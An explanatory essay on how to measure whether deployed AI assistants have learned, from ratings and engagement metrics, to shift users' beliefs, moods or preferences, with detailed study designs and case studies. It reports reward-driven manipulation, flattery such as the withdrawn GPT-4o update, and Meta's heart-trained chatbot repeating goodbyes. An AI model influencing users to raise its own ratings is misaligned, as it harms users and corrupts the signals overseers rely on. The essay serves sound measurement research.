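# Detecting whether deployed AI assistants have learned to shift users' beliefs, moods or preferences

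## What has to be shown

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are chat programs built on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of human writing to produce text. People use them to look things up and get work done, and many also consult them about decisions, worries and half-formed opinions. Companies train these assistants partly on how people rate their answers, and choose between candidate versions partly by how users react. An assistant can score well by serving its users, but it could also do so by changing them, since a user whose mood, opinions or wants have shifted may give better ratings. Showing that this has happened in a product now in use requires evidence for three separate claims: that users changed, that the assistant caused the change, and that training produced the assistant's behaviour because it earned reward.

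### How ratings shape an assistant

Models are first trained to predict text, then to imitate good example answers. Reinforcement learning follows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

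Many of the ratings come from paid annotators, who compare answers to the same prompt and follow written guidelines. Annotators cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on the annotators' choices and use it to score the model's answers. A user-feedback reward is a training signal built from what users do or say. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Meta from the heart emoji, which users attach to about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI chatbot. The team took a million examples, oversampled so that a tenth of them had hearts. They trained a model to predict whether a response would get a heart, and added that prediction to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version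 with no weight on them.

Feedback enters a second time when a company decides what to release. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who stay on the current one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes social chatbots that Meta took through 15 versions with user engagement as the stated goal. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch raised engagement in week-long tests. Some developers run the whole cycle on live traffic. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes serving versions of the coding model Composer to customers and turning their responses into reward. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for deployed models that learn continually from their own conversations.

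Annotators typically judge other people's conversations, whereas users judge conversations about their own plans or health. By the time users give their next rating, the assistant's earlier answers have already affected them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) illustrates the general problem with the example of a content recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by improving its predictions or by showing people things that make them more predictable, and the score doesn't reveal which it did.

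Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a numerical example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would rate the first theory at −100, but seeing it makes him rate every later one at +100. Three theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and each further theory adds 100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings over more than two steps will therefore always change his preferences in this way.

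The argument depends on a system that optimises over several exchanges, and much assistant training does not do this. Nie and colleagues, for instance, optimise only the final response in a fixed conversation. This weakens the worry but does not remove it, because one answer can lift the mood in which the user rates it, and release decisions are based on a week or more of behaviour. In toy environments, Krueger and colleagues found that learners given ordinary training tended not to act on the incentive to shift users, but that adding an outer loop, which repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best, could make them do so. A company that keeps whichever version has the best user metrics is running a roughly similar loop, though with far fewer rounds.

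Users may reward the wrong thing for more mundane reasons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) saw manipulative behaviour emerge in training with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they point out that people like agreement, rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and often cannot see everything the assistant did.

### Three claims about one user

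Suppose a woman is planning to open a bakery. At the start of the month she puts her confidence in the plan at 55 out of 100. She talks it over with an assistant most evenings, and at the end of the month she puts it at 80.

If she read the question the same way both times, she changed, but the assistant may not have been the cause. A landlord may have offered her a cheap lease in the second week, and she might then have reached 80 without ever talking to the assistant.

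Even if the assistant did cause the rise, and she would otherwise have stayed at 55, the claim about training can still be false. The assistant may have worked through her costs correctly, and the margins held up. It may have picked up an encouraging manner from the self-help writing in its training text, or the company that runs the app may have instructed it to be upbeat. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is a real example of an effect that training on ratings need not explain. In experiments with 10,101 participants, conversations with a model could shift people's beliefs and behaviour, but the researchers had given the model a covert goal in its instructions and, in one condition, had told it to use manipulative tactics. The results are therefore no evidence that training on ratings had taught the model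 to seek such effects.

The claim about training holds in the baker's case only if this sort of encouragement raised the score in earlier training, or when the developer chose which version to ship, and did so through its effect on users. The assistant must also be encouraging her now because of that training or selection.

Evidence that training reinforced a behaviour can also come before evidence that the behaviour affects users. The heart experiment at Meta showed that training strengthened certain behaviour because it earned reward. The team counted hearts and did not measure opinions or lasting mood, so the experiment did not show that either had changed.

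### Influence as a difference between two outcomes

Influence is a change in a user's beliefs, mood or preferences that would not have happened without the assistant, or with a different version of it. Statisticians use potential outcomes to write such comparisons between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Jerzy Neyman introduced the notation for randomized experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin later extended it to studies without random assignment. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) give a compact account of the notation in *Causal Inference*.

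Let Y(v) be what a user would believe, feel or want after a set period with version v of an assistant. For the baker, Y is her confidence at the end of the month. The effect of a new version on her is Y(new) − Y(old). But she lives through the month once, with one version, so a researcher can observe only one of the two values. Giving her the other version next month does not recover the missing value, because the first month will already have changed her. Statisticians call the inability to observe both values the fundamental problem of causal inference.

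Averages offer a way round it. Writing E for the average over all users,

E[Y(new) − Y(old)] = E[Y(new)] − E[Y(old)].

The right-hand side needs only an average under each version, and different people can supply the two averages, provided that the groups would have come out alike on the same version. If chance decides who gets which version, that condition holds apart from luck. If users decide, it can fail badly, as in this invented example of four people's confidence in their own plans:

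| User | Y(old) | Y(new) | Effect | Version the user chose | What a researcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | +5 | old | 40 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0 | old | 50 |
| C | 70 | 75 | +5 | new | 75 |
| D | 80 | 90 | +10 | new | 90 |

The new version raises confidence by 5 points on average, but a researcher who compares the people using each version finds a gap of 37.5 points. C and D would have been 30 points surer than A and B even on the old version. The other 7.5 points are the average effect of the new version on C and D, who picked it.

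The 30 points are due to self-selection. Users with certain traits choose a certain assistant, use it more or stay with it, so groups differ even if the assistant has changed no one. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training programme, where motivated people are more likely to enrol and would be more likely to find work even if they didn't. Self-selection can also raise a company's metrics. Krueger and colleagues describe a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. The audience becomes more extreme and the outlet's metrics may improve, even though no reader has changed their mind.

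Under this definition, an assistant can influence a user whose answers stay the same over time. Suppose the baker answers 55 at both the start and the end of the month. News of failing bakeries would have lowered her answer to 30, but the assistant's cheerfulness kept it at 55, so the assistant's effect is 25 points.

The notation also assumes that v refers to a single version. Companies often update a model without renaming the product. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so "a month of ChatGPT" may cover more than one version. "Without the assistant" is even vaguer, since the baker might have turned to a friend, a search engine or a rival chatbot, and each would give a different Y. Comparing two versions avoids that difficulty, but it shows no difference if both push users equally hard in the same direction. The simple form of the method also assumes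 that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other people received. Business partners who each consult an assistant and then talk to each other would break that assumption.

### Learned and incidental influence

Learned influence comes from behaviour that training or release decisions strengthened because changing users raised the reward or metric. Incidental influence is a side effect of behaviour that developers trained or chose for other reasons. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes drawing a diagram of what affects what and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward passes through the user's state of mind. Such a path gives the system an incentive to influence the user.

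If the assistant praises the bakery plan because annotators rated praise highly as good manners, the baker's extra confidence is incidental, because the score never depended on anyone's confidence. The influence is learned if praise made earlier users surer of their plans, surer users came back more often, and the company selected for return visits. The same praise can have both kinds of effect. It may brighten a user's mood just long enough for them to press thumbs-up, which is learned influence on mood, and also leave a lasting belief that is incidental because it never affected any score. Distinguishing these cases takes evidence about the training or the release decision, as well as measurements of users. Even for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days as too flattering, the company could say only that a new thumbs-up signal had probably contributed.

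None of this requires the model to intend anything. In the data that Han and colleagues used, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, since people tend to give hearts when a conversation is closing. After training, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version that put the most weight on hearts, and that version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who were still typing. Nobody at Meta had asked for this. Training made farewells more common because they scored well, and it could reinforce behaviour that changes users in the same way.

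An incentive also does not prove that the behaviour exists. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would raise the score, "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner does pick it up. A learner may not pick it up because training stops too early or because there is an easier way to a high score. The arithmetic of Bob's ratings shows only that the incentive is present.

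### Influence and manipulation

An assistant that correctly tells the baker that flour has become cheaper has influenced her, since she would not otherwise have believed it. Ordinary informing influences people through facts and reasons, and it is much of what they want from an assistant. Carroll and colleagues (2023) observe that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that some systems would be useless if they didn't, such as a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. Training can also teach an assistant to influence people by informing them. If users give high ratings to explanations that help them understand something, training strengthens behaviour that changes beliefs, and few would object.

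Detecting influence therefore does not settle whether it is manipulative. The 2023 paper finds that notions of manipulation draw on four considerations: whether the system had an incentive to change the person, whether it acted with intent (in the thin sense of working systematically towards an outcome), whether the person was unaware of the attempt, and whether it did harm. The difference between Y(new) and Y(old) does not by itself settle any of these. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, and count the attempt as a harm even when it fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with honest argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, considers whose interests the influence serves.

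Asking users may not settle the matter, because the assistant may also have changed their answer. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant soothes her worries about her health until she stops caring, she ends up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the instruction. For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues suggest in a 2023 paper asking people beforehand what they would want and afterwards whether they approve of the change.

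## Measuring beliefs, moods and preferences before and after

Y(new) and Y(old) are answers to a question that the researcher must choose before the study begins, and the result can depend on that choice. An assistant might improve the baker's mood without changing her forecast of the shop's profits, or change what she does with her savings without changing her mood or her forecast. In a before-and-after measurement, the researcher asks the same person the same questions before and after she uses the assistant. The difference between her answers also includes the effects of anything else that happened in between, and of having been asked the questions the first time.

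### Questions and scales

Beliefs are the easiest to measure. Researchers usually ask people to rate a statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. Large experiments on political persuasion use a similar scale. The statement should be narrow enough to mean the same thing each time people rate it. "My bakery will still be open in two years" is better than "My plan is good", and it also lets someone check later whether the baker's confidence was justified.

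People who start near either end of a scale have little room to move further toward it. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, so studying firm believers shows little about how much an assistant can strengthen a belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory. They instructed language models to argue for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and average belief moved substantially in both directions.

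Psychologists commonly measure mood with two ratings: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels, and arousal, which is how calm or stirred up they feel. A single question about how someone feels would mix the two, but an assistant could change one without the other. After a late-night talk about the bakery, for example, the baker might be no happier but much more keyed up. Moods shift within hours for many reasons, so researchers ask just before a session, just after it and again later in the day, preferably on several days. An improvement that fades by evening may matter little to the user's welfare, but it could still have led the user to give the assistant a thumbs-up.

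Loneliness and general well-being change more slowly. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions, such as how often a person feels that they lack companionship. Each answer scores 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. The World Health Organization's five-item well-being index covers the past two weeks and converts to a score out of 100. These scales suit studies that last weeks or months. If someone fills in the well-being index ten minutes after first trying an assistant, nearly all of the two weeks it covers came before they used the assistant.

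Long scales earn their length by averaging out noise. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, as opposed to passing error such as a bad night or a careless click. If one question has reliability r, then k comparable questions together have reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Four questions with a reliability of 0.5 each therefore make a scale with a reliability of 2/2.5 = 0.8.

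Preferences are harder to measure because people's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want. Suppose the baker first says she would rather keep her salaried job, and a month later says she would rather open the shop. She may want independence more than she did before, or she may now expect the shop to earn more. A researcher can partly separate these explanations by asking her both times to assume the same incomes: "Suppose the shop would certainly pay you £25,000 a year and the job £35,000. Which would you take?" If her answer changes, a change in her forecast is a less likely explanation.

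People can also state a preference without giving anything up for it. Researchers can add real stakes by offering people a list of choices involving money or time and carrying out one at random, so that any answer might count. They can also watch what people do, such as whether they pay a deposit or accept the offer of a last goodbye to an assistant.

Existing records sometimes show what people chose after talking to an assistant. Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, linked people's conversations with assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Among shoppers who had not visited the store in the past week, visits to the product the assistant had named rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers within a day. On days when people opened a product page at the store, 44% saw a product named in their own answer, compared with 1.5% for a matched answer given to someone else.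 The matching accounts for a product's general popularity, but may not account for shoppers who already leaned towards a product and revealed this in their question.

Records of what people do with their money are a firmer measure still. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) used the trading records of American investors whose wealth-management platform had introduced an assistant. Adopting it raised their investment in index funds, relative to individual stocks, by 7.6 percentage points, and reduced the return they lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average. The assistant seems to have influenced users to their benefit. But investors chose whether and when to start using it, so the estimate depends on the assumption that their investments would otherwise have changed in the same way as those of the comparison group.

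### What else changes between two answers

Suppose a scale of loneliness has a population mean of 50 and a reliability of 0.8, and a researcher recruits people because they score 80. Some of them are usually that lonely. Others usually score lower and happened to answer on a bad day. There are also people who usually score higher and answered on a good day, but fewer, because fewer people live that far from the mean. When everyone answers again on an ordinary day, the expected average is

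50 + 0.8 × (80 − 50) = 74.

The group appears to have improved by 6 points without any treatment, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. With a single question of reliability 0.5, the same group would fall to 65. Low scores rise for the same reason, so people recruited at 20 on the first scale would drift up to 26. A companion app that attracts people when they are loneliest will therefore appear to help them even if it does nothing, and a study of unusually cheerful people may wrongly find harm.

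A comparison group removes the problem if it regresses equally, as it should in a randomized trial, where chance assigns people to groups. If the recruits who use the assistant fall from 80 to 70 while the other recruits fall from 80 to 74, the estimated effect is

(70 − 80) − (74 − 80) = −4.

Subtracting the change in a comparison group from the general public would not remove the regression to the mean. Those people would start at about 50 and stay there, so researchers would still attribute the full 10 points to the assistant. It also helps to recruit people based on one measurement and then take a fresh one as the baseline, because most of the regression then happens before the study starts.

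Regression to the mean can also create false findings about who is most affected. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had an AI fact-check the claims of 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had marred the 2020 election. Confidence in those claims fell relative to the comparison groups, and it fell most among the strongest deniers. Regression alone would also make confidence fall most in that group. To learn whether the conversations worked better on the strongest deniers, researchers have to compare them with equally strong deniers who had a different conversation.

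Participants may also guess what the researcher wants and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. A comparison group offers weaker protection here. People who have just spent ten minutes hearing an AI argue against a belief, and then see the same rating scale again, can work out what the study is about. A comparison group that chatted about pets can't, so its members may see no reason to change their answers. Researchers can bury the question in a longer survey, ask it again weeks later under another heading, or use a choice that costs participants money. They can also tell some participants the aim and check whether this changes their answers.

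Answering the first questionnaire can change how people answer the second. Explaining a belief may expose gaps in it, and people who remember their earlier rating may repeat it to seem consistent, which hides real change. Researchers can check for these effects by skipping the first questionnaire for a random half of each group and seeing whether the final answers differ. People may also come to interpret the scale differently. If months of attentive replies from the assistant have raised the baker's standard for good company, she may rate herself as lonelier even though she has the same friends as before. Having her rate the loneliness of a few fictional people both times would show whether her standard had changed.

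News, weather and personal events, such as being offered a cheap lease, can also change users' beliefs, moods or preferences. These influences hardly matter over an hour, but over a month their effect can be much larger than the assistant's. To help separate the two, researchers can question a comparison group on the same dates, since it lives through the same month.

The first measurement should come before participants know which treatment they will get, since disappointment about the assignment could affect their answers. A measurement straight after the conversation can detect brief effects, but demand effects are also likely to be strongest then. A later measurement shows which effects lasted, but some participants will have dropped out by then, and they may differ from those who remain.

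### Conversations about conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is one of the best-known attempts to measure how talking to an AI affects a belief. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and explain why. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept those who rated it at 50 or more. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 60% of participants to three rounds of conversation in which the model, given their reasons and rating, argued against the theory. The other 40% had a conversation of the same form about a neutral topic. Everyone then rated the statement again.

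Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and by 12.3 points more in a second experiment. In relative terms, belief fell by 21% and 19% in the treatment groups and by 1% and 3% in the control groups. Control participants had also talked to an AI and rated their belief twice, so neither activity explains the gap. Regression to the mean was slight, probably because the two ratings were only minutes apart, too soon for people's mood or memory of the first rating to change much.

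The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, beliefs changed by an estimated 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −2.24 to 2.31). About 14% did not complete the follow-up. If they had all gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

In the first experiment, participants began by rating 15 popular conspiracy theories, and 72% then described and endorsed one of their own. The researchers worried that the questionnaire's list had suggested ideas to participants. In the second experiment, they dropped the list and softened the wording of the request to describe a theory, and the share fell to 65%.

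These figures come from the article as first published. In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to it because of faults in its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently between the manuscript and the analysis code, and that a merging error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The authors reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, updated in September 2026, has 748 and 1,346 participants in the two corrected samples and still shows a fall in belief of about 20%.

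Repeating the experiment is more reassuring than reanalyzing the same data. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Much of the other supporting work, including *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, involves members of the original team.

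The most useful follow-up for questions of measurement is Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*. One of its two experiments repeated the comparison with a control conversation, this time about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the treatment group and by 1.4 in the control group. The other experiment, with 1,290 people, kept the debunking conversation and changed one feature at a time:

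| What the researchers changed | Participants | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original treatment) | 333 | 10.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Presented the exchange as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be brief | 137 | 13.8 |
| Took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
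| Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 164 | 13.3 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments | 129 | 3.8 |

Question order, question wording and telling participants the aim made no detectable difference. If participants were mainly trying to please the researchers, one might expect telling them the aim to increase the fall. But each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 6 or 7 points, so it could easily have missed a demand effect of 2 or 3 points.

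The last row is better evidence against a large demand effect. The AI still told these participants that their theory was false, so they could guess the study's purpose about as easily as the others, yet their belief fell by only 3.8 points. This doesn't rule one out, because people may be more willing to give the answer they think researchers want when they have heard a sensible-looking reason to change their answer.

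Participants are less likely to give answers just to please the researchers when the questions are about something other than the original topic. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. One to two months later, returning participants were asked about a different event. After the Trump experiment, those who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life. After the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church, although general conspiracy beliefs were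 3.3 points lower than in the comparison groups. So there is only weak evidence that the effect carries over to new events.

In the same experiments, the measured effect depended on what the comparison group did. One comparison group talked to an AI about something irrelevant, and another read a list of the known facts. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment relative to the irrelevant conversation, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points relative to the list. The smaller figures estimate what the conversation adds to the facts alone, while the larger ones also include the effect of the facts.

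To test whether a new version of a deployed assistant changes its users, a study should compare them with people who use the old version for the same tasks, rather than with people who chat about pets. As in the Google DeepMind experiments, the researchers told the model what to argue, so the results provide no evidence about what it had learned in training.

### When a belief scale misses the influence

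A person can keep the same beliefs but act on them differently. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, designed a randomized trial to test this. In July 2026 they surveyed about 4,000 Americans and assigned each to one of four groups. One group received figures on past inflation. Another talked for up to five minutes with an AI assistant about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group got both, and the control group got neither. They then asked everyone about their beliefs and spending plans.

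With S for average spending, the four groups allow this comparison:

(S with both − S with conversation only) − (S with figures only − S with neither).

The first bracket is the effect of the inflation figures on spending among people who talked to the assistant, and the second is the same effect among people who did not. If the brackets differ, the conversation has changed how people act on the information. For example, a household might expect prices to rise by 5% and plan to buy a freezer before they do. If an assistant then suggests trimming the budget, the household might put off the purchase but still answer 5% when asked again about inflation.

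Respondents in the trial mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that this advice changed how respondents' expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But the conversation did little to change respondents' uncertainty about inflation, their accounts of what drives it or their understanding of economic concepts. A researcher who measured only those three things would have missed the effect on spending.

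Beliefs can also change without a matching change in behaviour. *Essays on Economics of Beliefs* (Galashin, 2023) describes an experiment without AI that gave 2,872 credit-card customers of a large bank expert forecasts of inflation and the exchange rate. The forecasts strongly affected what customers expected, but their card records did not show the changes in spending that standard economic models predict. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran experiments with participants who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory. AI models that argued for the theory raised belief in it but had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, whereas models that argued against it improved the posts a great deal. A study therefore has to measure both belief and behaviour to rule out influence.

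### Judging changed preferences

We can eventually check whether a change in the baker's forecast made it more accurate, but there is no such test for a changed preference. The user may not be able to judge the change reliably, because the assistant may have altered the standard she would use. If Bob, in Carroll and colleagues' example, took a satisfaction survey after the system had changed his tastes, it would record only his new enthusiasm for conspiracy theories.

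In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants whose model had argued for a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than did participants whose model had argued against one, and they reported more trust in AI. Because the experiments measured a belief, the researchers could use the facts to tell which group the model had misled. If they had measured a preference, the higher ratings might have been their only evidence, and would have favoured the wrong model.

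A researcher could instead ask the baker before the study which changes in herself she would welcome and which she would resent. If she is new to assistants, the one in the study cannot have shaped her answer. But many participants in a study of a popular product will have used it for months, so their "before" answers will already reflect some of its influence. People are also poor judges of things they have not tried. The baker may say in January that she would hate working weekends, then find by June, without anyone's influence, that she loves the Saturday rush. If researchers counted every departure from her January wishes as harm, they would have to count most learning as harm too.

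The baker's later self has the advantage of knowing what the new life is like. But her approval is hard to trust, because an assistant that changed what she wants may also have made her content with the change. Regret is more informative. If she looks back and wishes the assistant had pushed her less, its influence at least did not make her approve of it. Researchers who ask later selves should therefore look closely at the dissatisfied ones and be suspicious of a high average score.

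Asking after a break is a compromise. The baker stops using the assistant for a few weeks and then answers again. If her enthusiasm for the shop has faded, it probably depended on the evening conversations, and her judgement is now less influenced by them. The break has to be long enough for the habit to wear off, because in the first few days her answers may reflect missing the assistant. But a break cannot be relied on to undo the change. In the conspiracy experiments, the changes in belief had not detectably faded after two months. A preference that lasted as well would survive the break, and so would her approval of it.

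The three answers are most informative when compared. Suppose the baker says beforehand that she would never want to stake her savings, approves of staking them while she is using the assistant, and objects again after a month away. Only her approval differs, and she gave it when the assistant's influence was strongest. If she objects beforehand but approves both during use and after the break, her answers are equally consistent with her having learned something about herself and with the assistant having durably changed her to raise its own score. In either case, a randomized trial could establish that the assistant caused the change, but not which set of wants should count.

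For beliefs, researchers can also correct false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues followed the misleading conversations with corrections, which reversed the rise in belief. A researcher could likewise tell the baker how the assistant's encouragement had influenced her, then ask whether she still wants the shop. If she says no, that is good evidence that she rejects the influence. If she says yes, the difficulty remains, because no fact about her appetite for risk can serve as a correction.

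## What studies of heavy users can and cannot show

If an assistant changes its users, the change should be easiest to find in heavy users. But heavy users are also likely to be strongly self-selected. A man who talks to ChatGPT for two hours a night may have drifted away from his friends because of it, or he may have had few friends to begin with. Much of the evidence on chatbots and loneliness comes from comparing heavy users with lighter users, and most of it is consistent with either explanation.

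OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the best-known work of this kind in March 2025, as two linked studies. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed ChatGPT's records and surveyed its users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomized trial. Both looked at affective use, meaning use that shows emotional engagement, such as seeking comfort or expressing affection.

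### Who counted as a heavy user

The study of ChatGPT's records focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with the assistant in real time. Phang and colleagues expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. Starting in the last quarter of 2024, they ranked users each day by how many voice messages those users had sent. Anyone who reached the top 1,000 on any day joined the heavy group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. The comparison group was a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users.

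One busy day was therefore enough to qualify, so the group could include both people who talked to ChatGPT for hours every evening and people who once spent a long afternoon practising Spanish. The rule also selected people when their use was unusually high, so many of them would use the voice mode less afterwards through regression to the mean.

Phang and colleagues also began following people only after they had become heavy users, and acknowledge that this may have biased the results. If the voice mode had made someone dependent on it during their first month, the change would have happened before the first observation.

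In mid-November 2024 the team offered both groups a short survey and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The two groups gave similar answers, but heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group called it a friend or preferred it to human company. Users chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, although the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

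One of the survey's questions was whether using ChatGPT had increased or decreased the person's desire to interact with other people. To answer it, people had to guess how sociable they would have been without ChatGPT.

### Counting emotional cues

A language model classified the conversations, and no human read them. The team wrote 25 classifiers, each a prompt with a question about a conversation, such as whether the assistant used a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie". The model's output is yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If one of them detects something, the program runs the narrower classifiers linked to it. Of the 20 narrower ones, twelve apply to the user's messages, six to the assistant's, and two to an exchange between them.

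The team ran about 36 million of these checks on more than 3 million conversations. (OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, mentions nearly 40 million "interactions", which appears to be a count of checks rather than conversations.) Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did, and triggered some classifiers, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

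Phang and colleagues limited their closer analysis of heavy users to the roughly 6,000 who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Even in this group, affective use was concentrated among a small number of people. On most classifiers, most of them scored close to zero. Emotional cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people.

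The classifiers were only lightly checked against a small set of internal examples, but they do seem to detect real behavior. Among about 400 people with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend also expressed affection and sought support more often. This doesn't show whether they saw ChatGPT as a friend before they began behaving this way. Several of the classifiers measure the assistant's behavior, not the user's. If an assistant began calling everyone "honey", the count for pet names would rise even if no user had changed.

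Long conversations create another difficulty. When the team used the classifiers on conversations from the trial, they checked messages one by one and counted a conversation as emotional if any message triggered a classifier. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues checked for this by asking how often a flag would turn up in a random draw of K messages. For a conversation of N messages, m of them flagged, the answer is

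1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. A hundred-message conversation with a single flag scores 0.1 when K is 10, instead of 1. With this correction the heaviest users' scores came down somewhat, but the overall pattern remained.

The team followed heavy users for three months to see whether emotional cues became more common. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a given classifier. Most of the lines were flat or sloped down, and a small number sloped up. Some of the rising lines, which are the natural place to look for influence, would appear by chance. If someone has five conversations a day for 14 days, each with a fixed 20% chance of containing a cue, the change in the fitted line over the two weeks has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.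 About one in six such people would show a rise larger than that by chance.

Some people's use may really have become more emotional. Phang and colleagues say they could not tell whether the model or something in these people's lives had caused the change.

### A month with an assigned chatbot

In the trial, Fang and colleagues gave participants special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to one of three modes: text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Both voices used the same model, but with different written instructions. In the neutral voice, the model was told to be formal and efficient, and in the engaging voice, to express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory, an impersonal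 one, such as budgeting, or whatever they chose. The three modes and three kinds of conversation made nine conditions, with an average of 109 people in each.

The researchers used standard questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent socializing with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which covers signs of addiction such as preoccupation and loss of control. They measured loneliness and socializing before the study began, but first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week. If a condition made people dependent within days, that first measurement would already include the effect, and the change from then to the end of the month would understate it.

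The team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Completing it required filling in the main surveys, never missing more than three daily surveys in a row and holding at least ten conversations in the assigned mode. Dropout on this scale can leave the groups unlike each other. If lonely people got bored with the neutral voice and quit but stayed with the engaging one, the remaining groups would differ in loneliness even if neither voice had affected it.

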